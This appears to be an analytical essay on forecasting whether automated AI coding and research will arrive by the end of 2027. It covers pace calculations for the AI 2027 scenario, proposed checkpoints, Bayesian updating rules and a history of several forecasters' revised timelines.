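To turn a pace into a date, divide the time the scenario took by the pace and count from the scenario's start:

date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

The AI Futures Project counts from the start of April 2025, and its scenario puts the arrival of the Automated Coder at the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 28, which moves the arrival to around the start of August 2027. The scenario puts the Superhuman Coder in March 2027, so the same calculation for it starts from 23 months.

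| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder | Superhuman Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category, February | April 2028 | July 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February | December 2027 | March 2028 |
| 75% | Figure used in August | August 2027 | October 2027 |
| 84% | Median of the individual predictions, February | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| 90% | Top of the range, August | March 2027 | May 2027 |

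The Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2027 if the pace is at least 64% (21 months out of 33), and the Superhuman Coder does if it is at least 70%. February's headline figure of 65% is just above the first threshold, so small choices in the grading can change whether the method predicts that the Automated Coder will arrive by the deadline.

Counting from the start also shows that a short early delay can imply a longer one later. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as about one month behind. Five months of predicted progress had therefore taken about six months, which is about 83% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the Automated Coder would arrive more than four months late.

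### How far to trust the pace multiplier

The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions that the group graded in February were about computing power. Averaging within each category first, so that computing power counts only once, gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because it can track AI's abilities directly and cares less about how much computing power went into them. That is a good reason, and it is reassuring that the choice made the scenario look worse, but the choice still moved the projected date of the Automated Coder by about seven months.

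The group also changed its metrics between gradings. In August it dropped its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one it had missed on SWE-bench. Those predictions had become less relevant, but part of the rise from 65% to 75% may come from dropping them rather than from faster progress.

The group's biggest error was on a metric it had kept, a survey of how much the public cares about AI. Readers of the August update by Lifland and colleagues disagreed about the survey, and some thought it shouldn't count towards a forecast of coding ability because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. Leaving it out would have raised the average. The forecasters suspected that they had picked a bad survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. One reader trusted the survey more than the forecasters' impression, because the people the forecasters meet are unusually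 interested in AI. The case for leaving the survey out of a coding forecast is strong, but it would have been stronger if the group had made it before seeing the result.

The time horizon has two scores because the group's original graph contained an error. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66x the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04x the pace of a corrected central curve from the group's 2025 model. The original graph is the right one for judging the forecasters' record because it is the one they published. The corrected curve is more useful for predicting the Automated Coder because it shows what the model implied for a scenario that reaches a Superhuman Coder in March 2027.

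The AI Futures Project also grades its own forecasts. For most metrics this isn't a serious problem, because it published a spreadsheet and anyone can look up OpenAI's revenue. But nobody can observe uplift directly, so the project has to guess both the old value and the new one. In a reply to a reader, it said that its grade for uplift was arguably unfairly harsh and that it badly wanted better measurements. An outside grader with the same evidence might easily have given 17% or 100%.

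A deeper problem is that the calculation assumes a constant pace, while the scenario is mainly about acceleration. In the February grading, the group estimated that a constant 65% pace would bring full automation of coding in late 2027. When it allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the date moved to mid-2028. A commenter on the Second Thoughts article objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories, steady progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that getting the steady part right doesn't make the leap likely. This is a fair criticism of any grade based on 2025, although *AI 2027* does describe a mechanism for the leap, which is AI speeding up AI research.

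By November there was some evidence about that mechanism. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7x as fast, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Progress averaging 75% of the scenario's pace had not shown that the most important metric might soon be ahead.

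This result is fragile, however. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9x as fast by the end of 2026. If better software accounts for two thirds of AI progress, as Greenblatt assumes, overall progress would be about 1.6x as fast. The 1.7x is only just above this. METR's lower estimate of total acceleration, which Lorica also cites, is 1.4x. That would put AI's contribution at only about 1.3x, behind the scenario.

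The time horizon also suggests that progress is behind the scenario. In February the group said that a central trajectory at *AI 2027*'s speed would reach an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The likely figure now is 3 to 7 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would need another 15 to 19 months to reach three weeks. Progress is therefore five months ahead of the scenario or more than a year behind it, depending on the metric, and averaging the two would hide the most important disagreement.

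### Checkpoints for 2027

Good checkpoints for 2027 should distinguish a world on course for an Automated Coder by December from one in which recent trends merely continue. In a reply to readers in spring, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, said that an obvious upward bend in METR's trend would make it expect the Automated Coder much sooner, and that a solid trend in uplift would be even better evidence.

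METR's trend can be compared with Kokotajlo's estimate that an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. If the horizon grew steadily from between 3 and 7 hours to that level by the end of December, it would be 100 to 150 hours at the end of June. At the current doubling time, it would be 12 to 27 hours in June. A June threshold of 40 hours lies between these ranges and leaves some room for growth to speed up late in the year.

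If an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x coding uplift, and uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, a forecast of one by the end of 2027 implies uplift of about 9x at the end of June 2027. Starting from Greenblatt's 1.75x for April 2026 and using the same doubling time gives about 6x. Uplift has to be measured in a trial, because staff at Anthropic already reported about 12x, more than either figure, in October's informal polls.

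The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. If the odds of success keep growing at the same pace, the success rate will reach about 64% by the end of March.

| Date | Threshold | If recent trends continue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | OpenAI's agents finish 75% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided | About 64% | OpenAI's reports on research acceleration |
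| 30 June 2027 | The best 80% time horizon is at least 40 hours | 12 to 27 hours | METR's time-horizon measurements |
| 30 June 2027 | AI makes coding at least 9x as fast on a fixed set of tasks | About 6x | A randomised trial by METR or another outside evaluator |
| 30 June 2027 | Anthropic's models improve at least 3x as fast as before October 2025 | About 2x | A repeat of METR's assessment, using the same method |
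| 1 July 2027 | AI can do virtually all AI research and development at one company | Not met | Company risk reports that an outside evaluator has checked |
| 30 September 2027 | Agents without engineers outperform engineers who have only the tools of 2020, over at least a month | Uncertain | A trial inside an AI company, with reviewers who don't know who did the work |

The July date tests Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI. A failure then would be much weaker evidence about the Automated Coder, which is far easier to achieve. The September trial would test for the Automated Coder almost directly, about two months after it is due at the 75% pace.

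Several of these results may never appear. METR has said only that it is considering new kinds of trial, its tasks may again become too easy to measure the best models, and OpenAI can stop publishing its figures at any time. A missing result shouldn't count as a failed checkpoint, since a company might withhold a figure to avoid embarrassment or to hide its lead from competitors.

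## How should the probability change as the deadline approaches?

Even if nobody publishes any of those results, a forecaster has to lower her probability with each month of 2027 that passes without the event, because less time remains before the deadline. How far she should lower it depends on when she expected the event to happen.

### A year without the event

Let F(t) be the probability she originally gave to the event happening by time t. If she reaches t and it hasn't happened, she can rule out all the futures in which it came earlier. Those had a total probability of F(t), so 1 − F(t) is left. The futures in which the event comes after t but by the deadline D have a probability of F(D) − F(t). Her new deadline probability is therefore:

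(F(D) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Suppose a forecaster said at the start of 2026 that the event had a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2027. She assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of the event happening in a given month, if it hasn't happened yet, is the same every month. A chance of about 2.1% a month gives 40% over two years and 22.5% over one. If 2026 passes without the event, she should lower her forecast to 22.5%.

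The other forecaster put 5% on 2026 and 35% on 2027, perhaps because he expected the necessary models to finish training in 2027. If 2026 passes without automation, his forecast should be 0.35 / 0.95, or about 37%. The table continues both forecasts through 2027, assuming he divided his 35% into 5, 7, 10 and 13 percentage points for the four quarters.

| Start of | Constant hazard: by the end of 2027 | Constant hazard: in the next quarter | Rising hazard: by the end of 2027 | Rising hazard: in the next quarter |
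|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 22.5% | 6% | 37% | 5% |
| April 2027 | 17% | 6% | 33% | 8% |
| July 2027 | 12% | 6% | 28% | 12% |
| October 2027 | 6% | 6% | 18% | 18% |

With a rising hazard, the probability that the event happens by the deadline falls all year, while the chance that it happens in the next quarter more than triples. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, explain this with tourists who reach a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. There is a 60% chance that the bus still runs this late, and if it does, it is equally likely to come in any five-minute interval before midnight. By 11:55 the chance that it will come at all has fallen from 60% to 20%, but the chance that it will come in the next five minutes has risen from 10% to 20%. Likewise, a forecaster in October 2027 could put the chance of the event happening by the deadline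 at its lowest yet and the chance of it happening in the next three months at its highest.

The two forecasters both gave 40%, so that figure couldn't distinguish them, but after a year without news their probabilities differ by more than 14 points. Forecasters should therefore publish the whole curve, or at least a figure for each quarter. In a spring 2026 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt published several points, giving AI research and development a 7% chance of reaching parity by the end of 2026, 19% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2028. If parity hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, and we ignore everything else he has learned since the post, the 19% becomes 12 / 93, or 13%, and the 30% becomes 25%. His curve then implies a 13% chance during 2027 and, if that year also passes without parity, 14% during 2028, so he is closer to the forecaster with the constant hazard rate.

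### When a checkpoint succeeds or fails

Suppose the forecaster at 37% has chosen a checkpoint for early 2027. He thinks it has a 75% chance of succeeding if the event will happen by the deadline and a 25% chance if it won't. Imagine 100 possible futures. The event happens in time in 37 of them, and the checkpoint succeeds in about 28 of those. It also succeeds in about 16 of the other 63. If it succeeds, he is in one of 44 futures, and the event happens in time in 28 of them, so he should raise his forecast to 64%. If it fails, he is in one of the other 56, and the event happens in time in 9 of them, so he should lower his forecast to 16%.

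This is Bayes' rule, and it is quicker to apply with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the event is coming in time / chance of the result if it isn't)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which here is 3 for a success and 1/3 for a failure. The two chances are the forecaster's own guesses, and the updated forecast depends heavily on them. If he had said 60% and 40% instead of 75% and 25%, a success would raise his forecast only to 47% and a failure would lower it only to 28%.

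Passing a very demanding checkpoint should change a forecast much more than failing it. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of passing if the event will happen by the deadline and a 5% chance if it won't. A pass multiplies the odds by six, which raises a probability of 37% to 78%. A failure lowers it from 37% to only 30%, because failure was likely in either case. People who say a forecast has collapsed because AI missed a very ambitious target usually overlook this.

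If the checkpoint is due in June, he should first adjust for the time that has passed, which brings his probability to 28% at the end of the month. The 75% and 25% must then describe only futures in which the event hasn't happened by June, since he has already ruled out the others.

### Why the forecast shouldn't drift

Before the result, the forecaster gave the checkpoint a 44% chance of success. His two possible new forecasts average 0.44 × 64% + 0.56 × 16%, or about 37%, which was his original forecast. Applying Bayes' rule correctly always gives this result. A sequence of forecasts is a martingale if the expected value of the next forecast equals the present one. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) uses this property as its standard for an ideal forecast.

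If a forecaster can predict which way his probability will move, his current number is wrong. If he expects a strong new model in March, and expects his probability to average 45% after its release, his forecast should already be 45% in February. He should change it in March only if the model is better or worse than he expected.

The average of the possible next forecasts must equal the current forecast, but it can be obvious which way the forecast will probably move. In January 2027 the forecaster with the constant hazard rate knows that she will probably lower her forecast by February. There is a 98% chance that the event won't happen that month and she will lower her forecast from 22.5% to 20.9%, and a 2% chance that it will happen and she will raise it to 100%. The average is still 22.5%. Most correct forecasts of this kind fall every month when the event doesn't happen, so a year of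 declines doesn't by itself show that she should have started lower.

Over many revisions, a forecaster should still sometimes be surprised in each direction. The AI Futures Project opened its April 2026 update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Updating in both directions is a good thing to promise, but it doesn't prove that any one revision was the right size.

### Several results from the same cause

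Multiplying likelihood ratios is safe only if each result adds new information. Suppose a company releases an unusually strong model, and within a month it beats expectations on METR's time horizon, on Epoch AI's index and on a test of research tasks. If each result had a likelihood ratio of 3, a forecaster who treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability from 37% to 94%.

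But a model that does very well on one of these tests will probably do well on the others, whether or not the event is coming in time. So he should ask how likely the index score is given the time horizon he has already seen. Perhaps a high score now has a 96% chance if the event is coming in time and an 80% chance if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the third result also has a ratio of 1.2, the three together multiply his odds by 4.3 and take him to 72%, rather than the 94% that comes from counting the same model three times.

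The same problem affects forecasts and commentary. In November, METR's report on Anthropic led to new estimates from several forecasters and to many articles. Someone who raises her forecast after reading the report, again after reading the AI Futures Project's response, and again after reading a newspaper's account of that response is mostly counting METR's judgement again, since the response adds only the forecasters' own reasoning.

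Agreement between methods can be similarly misleading. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated research taste, uplift, Anthropic's automation levels and the relation between uplift and benchmark scores, and got dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. That range is fairly narrow, but the methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overstate their uplift, or if its models' benchmark scores have risen unusually fast, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

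### When forecasters disagree about how progress works

So far the forecaster has had one curve, but in practice he may be undecided between different accounts of progress. For example, Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that people strongly disagree about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions.

A forecaster who is unsure whether growth will be steady or accelerating can give each possibility a weight. Suppose he finds them equally plausible, and the event has a 10% chance of happening by the deadline under steady growth and a 60% chance under accelerating growth. His forecast is 35%. Suppose also that a checkpoint has a 20% chance of success under steady growth and 70% under accelerating growth. If it succeeds, the weight on accelerating growth rises to 78% and his forecast to 49%. If it fails, the weight drops to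 27% and his forecast to 24%.

Even if every checkpoint goes well, the forecaster cannot get above 60% by changing the weights on his models, because that is the probability under the accelerating model. To go higher, he needs evidence that the accelerating model's probability is too low.

The same result can also change forecasts for different deadlines in opposite directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that most scenarios in which AI research is fully automated before 2028 seemed to need a breakthrough that broke the trend. A year of progress on trend therefore made automation before 2028 less likely. He saw a reasonable case that the same year should raise the probability of automation by 2033, because it made the trend more trustworthy, but he didn't think this outweighed the other reasons for pessimism.

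A forecaster with a computer model can update by simulating thousands of futures and discarding those that don't match what has happened. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI was by then making progress 1.7x as fast. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. They then also required that AI had been making progress only 1.2x as fast in May, which made the forecast later because it implied slower growth than in most of the remaining futures.

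Filtering of this kind is correct if the model is right. But the group's August model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance, and a result that unlikely is also evidence against the model. Suppose you were 90% confident in a model that gave the result a 4% chance, and the alternative gave it 40%. Your confidence in the model should fall to 47%, and its filtered forecast should get about half the weight in your own. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

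### The last few months

Foster and Stine show that news can matter much more near the target date. They simulated a quantity that moves up and down over 40 periods, and forecast the probability that it would end below a certain level. Each shock lost a fifth of its effect every period, so early shocks had almost no effect on the final value. The forecast stayed close to 73% until about period 25.

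AI models don't lose their abilities from one quarter to the next, so a time horizon measured in spring is good evidence about December. A forecaster whose probability hardly moves until autumn has probably ignored some evidence. The probability can still change unevenly in the final months, for several reasons.

The probability can fall in steps, because companies finish new models months apart. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three models, due in April, August and December 2027, a 10% chance of being the first that can automate software work, and puts the other 70% on later models. If April's model falls short, she should lower her forecast for the end of 2027 from 30% to 22%, then keep it there until August because she expects no new models in between. If August's model also falls short, she should lower it to 12.5%. A delay of a few weeks could then push the last model into January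 and reduce her forecast almost to zero, although AI would be no less capable than before.

Outsiders also learn about events late. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). A forecaster who has heard nothing therefore can't rule out every future in which the event has already happened. Let G(t) be the probability that it has happened and become public by time t. The formula becomes:

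(F(D) − G(t)) / (1 − G(t))

Suppose news always takes three months to come out. On 1 October 2027 the forecaster with the rising hazard rate can rule out only events before July, so he should say 23 / 83, or 28%. A company insider who knew that the event hadn't happened yet would say 18%. On 1 January 2028 the forecaster should say 18%, even though the deadline has passed, because he can rule out only events before October. If the resolution criteria required public proof by the deadline, only events before October would count, and his original forecast would have been 27% instead of 40%.

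Late changes in policy have less effect than early ones, because a slowdown can't prevent something that has already happened. A law that removed nine tenths of the remaining chance would lower his forecast by 30 points if it took effect on 1 April, but by only 16 if on 1 October.

A successful checkpoint may also make a slowdown more likely by alarming governments or the companies themselves. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 10%, and the event has a 37% chance without one and a 4% chance with one. The overall forecast is 34%. A successful checkpoint might raise the chance of a slowdown to 25%, and the event's chances to 64% without one and 6% with one. The overall forecast then rises by 16 points to about 50%, while the forecast that assumes no slowdown rises by 27 points.

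### Testing whether a forecast moves too much

A forecaster could apply these rules badly by swinging between 30% and 70% with each month's headlines. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test for such swings that doesn't require knowing the right forecast.

A forecast's movement can be measured as the sum of its squared changes, and the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. So people who keep changing their forecasts should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

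The proof takes one line of algebra. If the forecast goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Since q should equal p on average, the right-hand side should average zero. The average will be positive if forecasts above 50% tend to fall and forecasts below 50% tend to rise, so the test detects drift towards 50%.

No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so the expected movement over a question's whole life equals the uncertainty of the first forecast. For a forecast that starts at 37%, that is 0.37 × 0.63, or about 0.23. Here are three paths a forecast could take if the event doesn't happen.

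| Successive forecasts | Squared changes | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| 37%, 34%, 28%, 20%, 10%, 0% | 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.03 |
| 37%, 50%, 35%, 55%, 30%, 0% | 0.017, 0.023, 0.040, 0.063, 0.090 | 0.23 |
| 37%, 60%, 35%, 65%, 30%, 0% | 0.053, 0.063, 0.090, 0.123, 0.090 | 0.42 |

The last path has nearly twice the expected movement, but that doesn't show that the forecaster overreacted. The evidence may have pointed one way and then the other. The first path has an eighth of the expected movement and may also be correct. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate changes the probability very little if the event never happens and makes one large jump if it does. Only the average movement over both cases has to be 0.23.

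Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much a single forecaster's probability must move before the movement counts as evidence of error. By their formula, a correct forecaster who starts at 37% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement (the sum of squared changes) above about 2.6. They think the true limit is lower, perhaps half that. But even someone who changed her forecast by 30 points every month for a year would reach only 1.08. Very little movement on a single path can't show that a forecaster is wrong either, because a correct forecast can approach the outcome in tiny steps.

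The test becomes useful with many questions. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which takes about 13 settled questions with forecasts that start at 37%. Thirteen questions about AI in 2027 would provide much less evidence than 13 unrelated ones, because most of the answers would depend on the same few models.

Forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 geopolitical events showed 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half. Prices on a sports betting exchange moved only about 5% too much, and the probabilities from a baseball website's algorithm moved about 7% too little.

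Random error in the reported numbers also adds movement. If a forecaster's figure is off by about five points in a random direction each time, every update adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005. Twelve monthly updates add 0.06, about a quarter of the expected total. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) addresses the same problem when applying the test to AI agents' beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin didn't think error of a plausible size could explain the 20%. They also point out that the test should detect random fluctuations in someone's real opinion.

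Uncertainty can rise in some months. When a forecast goes from 20% to 40%, its uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), rises from 0.16 to 0.24. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its range of dates for the Automated Coder. The project replied that it should on average, but that the range could easily widen if the event began to look further away, because the probability would spread over more years.

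### A monthly update

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied more than 400,000 forecasts from a four-year tournament and found that the most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts. This is partly because people who made small changes had better first forecasts and so had less to correct. But the habit also seems teachable. The researchers wrote in Scientific American that they gave an hour of training to about half of their forecasters, chosen at random, and that the trained group then made smaller, more frequent updates and was more accurate.

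But small steps are wrong when the evidence is strong. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An AI forecaster should therefore be equally suspicious of a ten-point move after an impressive demonstration and a three-point move after an important checkpoint fails.

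A monthly update could go like this:

1. Start from last month's curve, with a probability for each remaining quarter and for everything after the deadline.
2. Check whether the event has happened. If it hasn't, remove the futures that you can now rule out, allowing for the delay before outsiders would know, and rescale the rest.
3. List the month's new results and group those that come from the same model or the same report.
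4. For each group, estimate how likely the results were if the event is coming in time and if it isn't, given what you already knew. Do this before you see the results if you can.
5. Multiply the odds by each likelihood ratio. If you use several models of progress, change their weights instead.
6. Write down what you would say after each possible outcome of the next checkpoint, and make sure that the average matches your new forecast.
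7. Adjust for any change in the chance of a slowdown, then publish the new curve with your reasons.

Suppose that on 1 July 2027 the forecaster with the rising hazard rate is confident that the event hasn't happened. The passage of time has brought his probability to 28%, or odds of 23 to 60. METR then reports that the best 80% time horizon is well short of 40 hours. He had decided beforehand that such a shortfall was three times as likely if the event wasn't going to happen by the deadline, so his odds fall to 23 to 180, or 11%. But a randomised trial also finds that AI makes coding nine times as fast. He judges this result twice as likely if the event is going to happen by the deadline, even given the short horizon, so he raises his probability to 20%.

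The next checkpoint is a trial in September of agents working without engineers. Leaving aside the passage of time, his forecast would be 51% if the agents won and 6% if they lost. He gives them a 32% chance of winning, so the average is 20%, which matches his current forecast. If he thought they had a 50% chance, the average would be 28%, and he would have to change one of his numbers before publishing. He sees no new reason to worry about a slowdown, so he publishes 9% for the third quarter, 11% for the fourth and 80% for later, and starts from those figures in August.

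## How have forecasters changed their estimates for 2027?

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts several times since it published *AI 2027*, giving reasons each time. Its dates moved later through 2025 and earlier in 2026, but they can't be read as a single series because the group changed which milestones it was forecasting. In 2025 it mostly gave dates for what it now calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It switched to the Automated Coder in December 2025, and in November 2026 it focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher.

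| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point |
| July and August 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 | New evidence and model corrections |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 | Mostly model corrections |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | First forecast of this milestone |
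| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Mostly new evidence |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and a clearer condition |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | New evidence, mainly from METR |

### Later dates in 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was 2027 from the end of 2022 until early 2025. He moved it to 2028 two months before *AI 2027* came out, because Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him that AI would still have a lot to learn after it did well on benchmarks. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033. The AI Futures Project attributes this to corrections to its model and to METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down.

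In August Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029, the day after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would produce a jump in 2025, perhaps to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but this didn't happen. He calculated for Redwood Research that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Progress had sped up, but without the jump that would have made automation before 2028 much more likely, so Kokotajlo's revision was reasonable even though AI had not fallen behind its trend.

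The AI Futures Project's model changed far more in December. With Lifland's median settings, the predicted arrival of a Superhuman Coder moved back about five years, from January 2027 in the old version to December 2031 in the new one.

| What changed in the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Estimates of how time horizons grow, and other settings | 1 year |
| A smaller speed-up from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
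| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments counted as a limit on research | 1 year |

The revision in the second row mostly corrects a mistake. The old model relied on the implicit assumption that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, AI software would permanently improve twice as fast. In reality, researchers use up the easy improvements, so the same effort achieves less over time. The old model also had a bug that overstated how much AI would speed up research in the years before a Superhuman Coder.

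Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from a measurement, METR's 80% time horizon, which had grown more slowly than the group expected. About three years came from the corrections in the second and fourth rows, which the group could have made in April 2025 without any new evidence. So it would have been badly wrong to report that AI had fallen five years behind.

Lifland's own forecast moved much less than the model's. In April 2025 his median for a Superhuman Coder was 2030, although the model gave December 2028, because he suspected the model had errors nobody had found. In December 2025 he put the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, in 2032.

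Kokotajlo accepted a median of late 2029 for the Automated Coder mainly because that was the model's output. His intuition was that "we just aren't more than 5 years away", but he thought his intuition, rather than the model, was probably wrong. He also wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next update to be earlier, so his published median was probably later than his actual estimate.

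### Earlier dates in 2026

In the same December post, Kokotajlo listed evidence that would change his forecast. He would expect automation sooner if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if it only doubled. He also thought benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two.

By April, progress on benchmarks had sped up instead, and Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because Kokotajlo had said in advance what would change his forecast, it is easier to believe that he was responding to the evidence and not to that winter's excitement about coding agents.

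The April revision had two main parts. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder needed from three working years to one. METR's first estimate of the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about an hour. Going from an hour to three working years takes about 12.6 doublings, so the faster doubling time brings the date forward by about 19 months. The lower requirement then removes another six. (His median moved by less than these add up to, partly because the full model already had the doublings speeding up.)

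The first part is based on measurements, but it does not entirely reflect new abilities, because the group had switched to METR's new task set, which showed faster growth than the old one even for the same models. The second part is Kokotajlo's judgement about how much an AI needs to be able to do, which METR did not measure.

In August the group wrote that its timelines "haven't changed much". That is true of Lifland, whose median for the Automated Coder moved about six months, to January 2030. Kokotajlo's median moved only about seven months earlier, to November 2027, but this raised his probability of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027 from below 50% to above it.

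Lifland and colleagues published three points on each forecaster's curve, which allow a rough estimate of the rest.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Rough chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | Just over 50% |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 30% |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 18% |

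The last column comes from drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% points. The real curves probably bend, so these figures could easily be off by several points.

Most of the changes in August were to the method, since the group had added forecasts based on uplift and revenue to the one based on time horizons. It had also decided to assume no slowdown, which can make a forecast earlier without any change in AI. This assumption probably had a small effect, but it means the August dates are not fully comparable with those from April.

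### Greenblatt and Clark

Greenblatt also brought his forecast forward in spring 2026, after a year in which he had grown more doubtful about automation before 2028. His probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to about 26%. He explained in a post for Redwood Research that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had each beaten his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then did so again. He had seen agents complete software projects that would have taken people months or years, including Claude's C compiler. He also expected AI companies to train models with much more computing power in 2026, and thought that better software for organising agents would get more out of existing models.

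He weighed this against evidence for later dates. AI's judgement was improving slowly, and his agents had done "a lot of stupid stuff" when he tried to automate research. He warned that his numbers were unstable, and that a week of further thought had moved him moderately towards later dates.

His probability of full automation rose by a factor of about 1.7 from the old 15%. His 30% estimate is for parity by the end of 2028, which is a different milestone, so comparing it with the 15% would wrongly suggest that his probability had doubled.

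By August he privately estimated the speed-up of AI research work at 1.7x. In November he helped Ajeya Cotra with the modelling behind a post in which she wrote that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In spring her median for parity in AI research had been early 2030, about a year earlier than his. A naive extrapolation isn't a forecast, so it doesn't justify replacing either median with "within a year".

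Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more confident than either. In May 2026 he put the chance of automated AI research at about 30% by the end of 2027 and over 60% by the end of 2028. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2027 and nothing else changes, those figures imply at least a 43% chance that it happens in 2028 (30 points out of the remaining 70). Clark's probability for the end of 2028 was more than twice Greenblatt's. Clark knows Anthropic from the inside, which is a good reason to take his estimate seriously, but he also has a stake in the company. He and Greenblatt may also have meant slightly different events.

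### The update of 10 November 2026

Five days after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, Lifland and colleagues said they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their median dates ranged from May to November. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. He was the most bullish of the group, but his median still moved by at least 13 months. Comparing the new dates instead with his August median for the Automated Coder, November 2027, would have shown little or no change.

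Lifland's estimate changed even more. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would also have an Automated Coder, so his probability for an Automated Coder by the end of 2027 must be at least as high as his probability for a Superhuman AI Researcher. His probability for the Automated Coder must therefore have risen from about 18% to more than 50% in twelve weeks.

The forecasters reached their new dates by using several methods to extrapolate from the 1.7x speed-up due to AI that they had calculated from METR's report.

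| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without speeding up further |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | AI keeps taking over research tasks as it has so far |
| Uplift per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | December 2027 | Anthropic staff have reported their uplift accurately |
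| The same, with a different starting point | July 2027 | AI gave no meaningful speed-up a year ago |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Uplift keeps growing exponentially |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | AI can keep accelerating through better software alone |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only futures with a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 | The model is right about how automation feeds back into progress |

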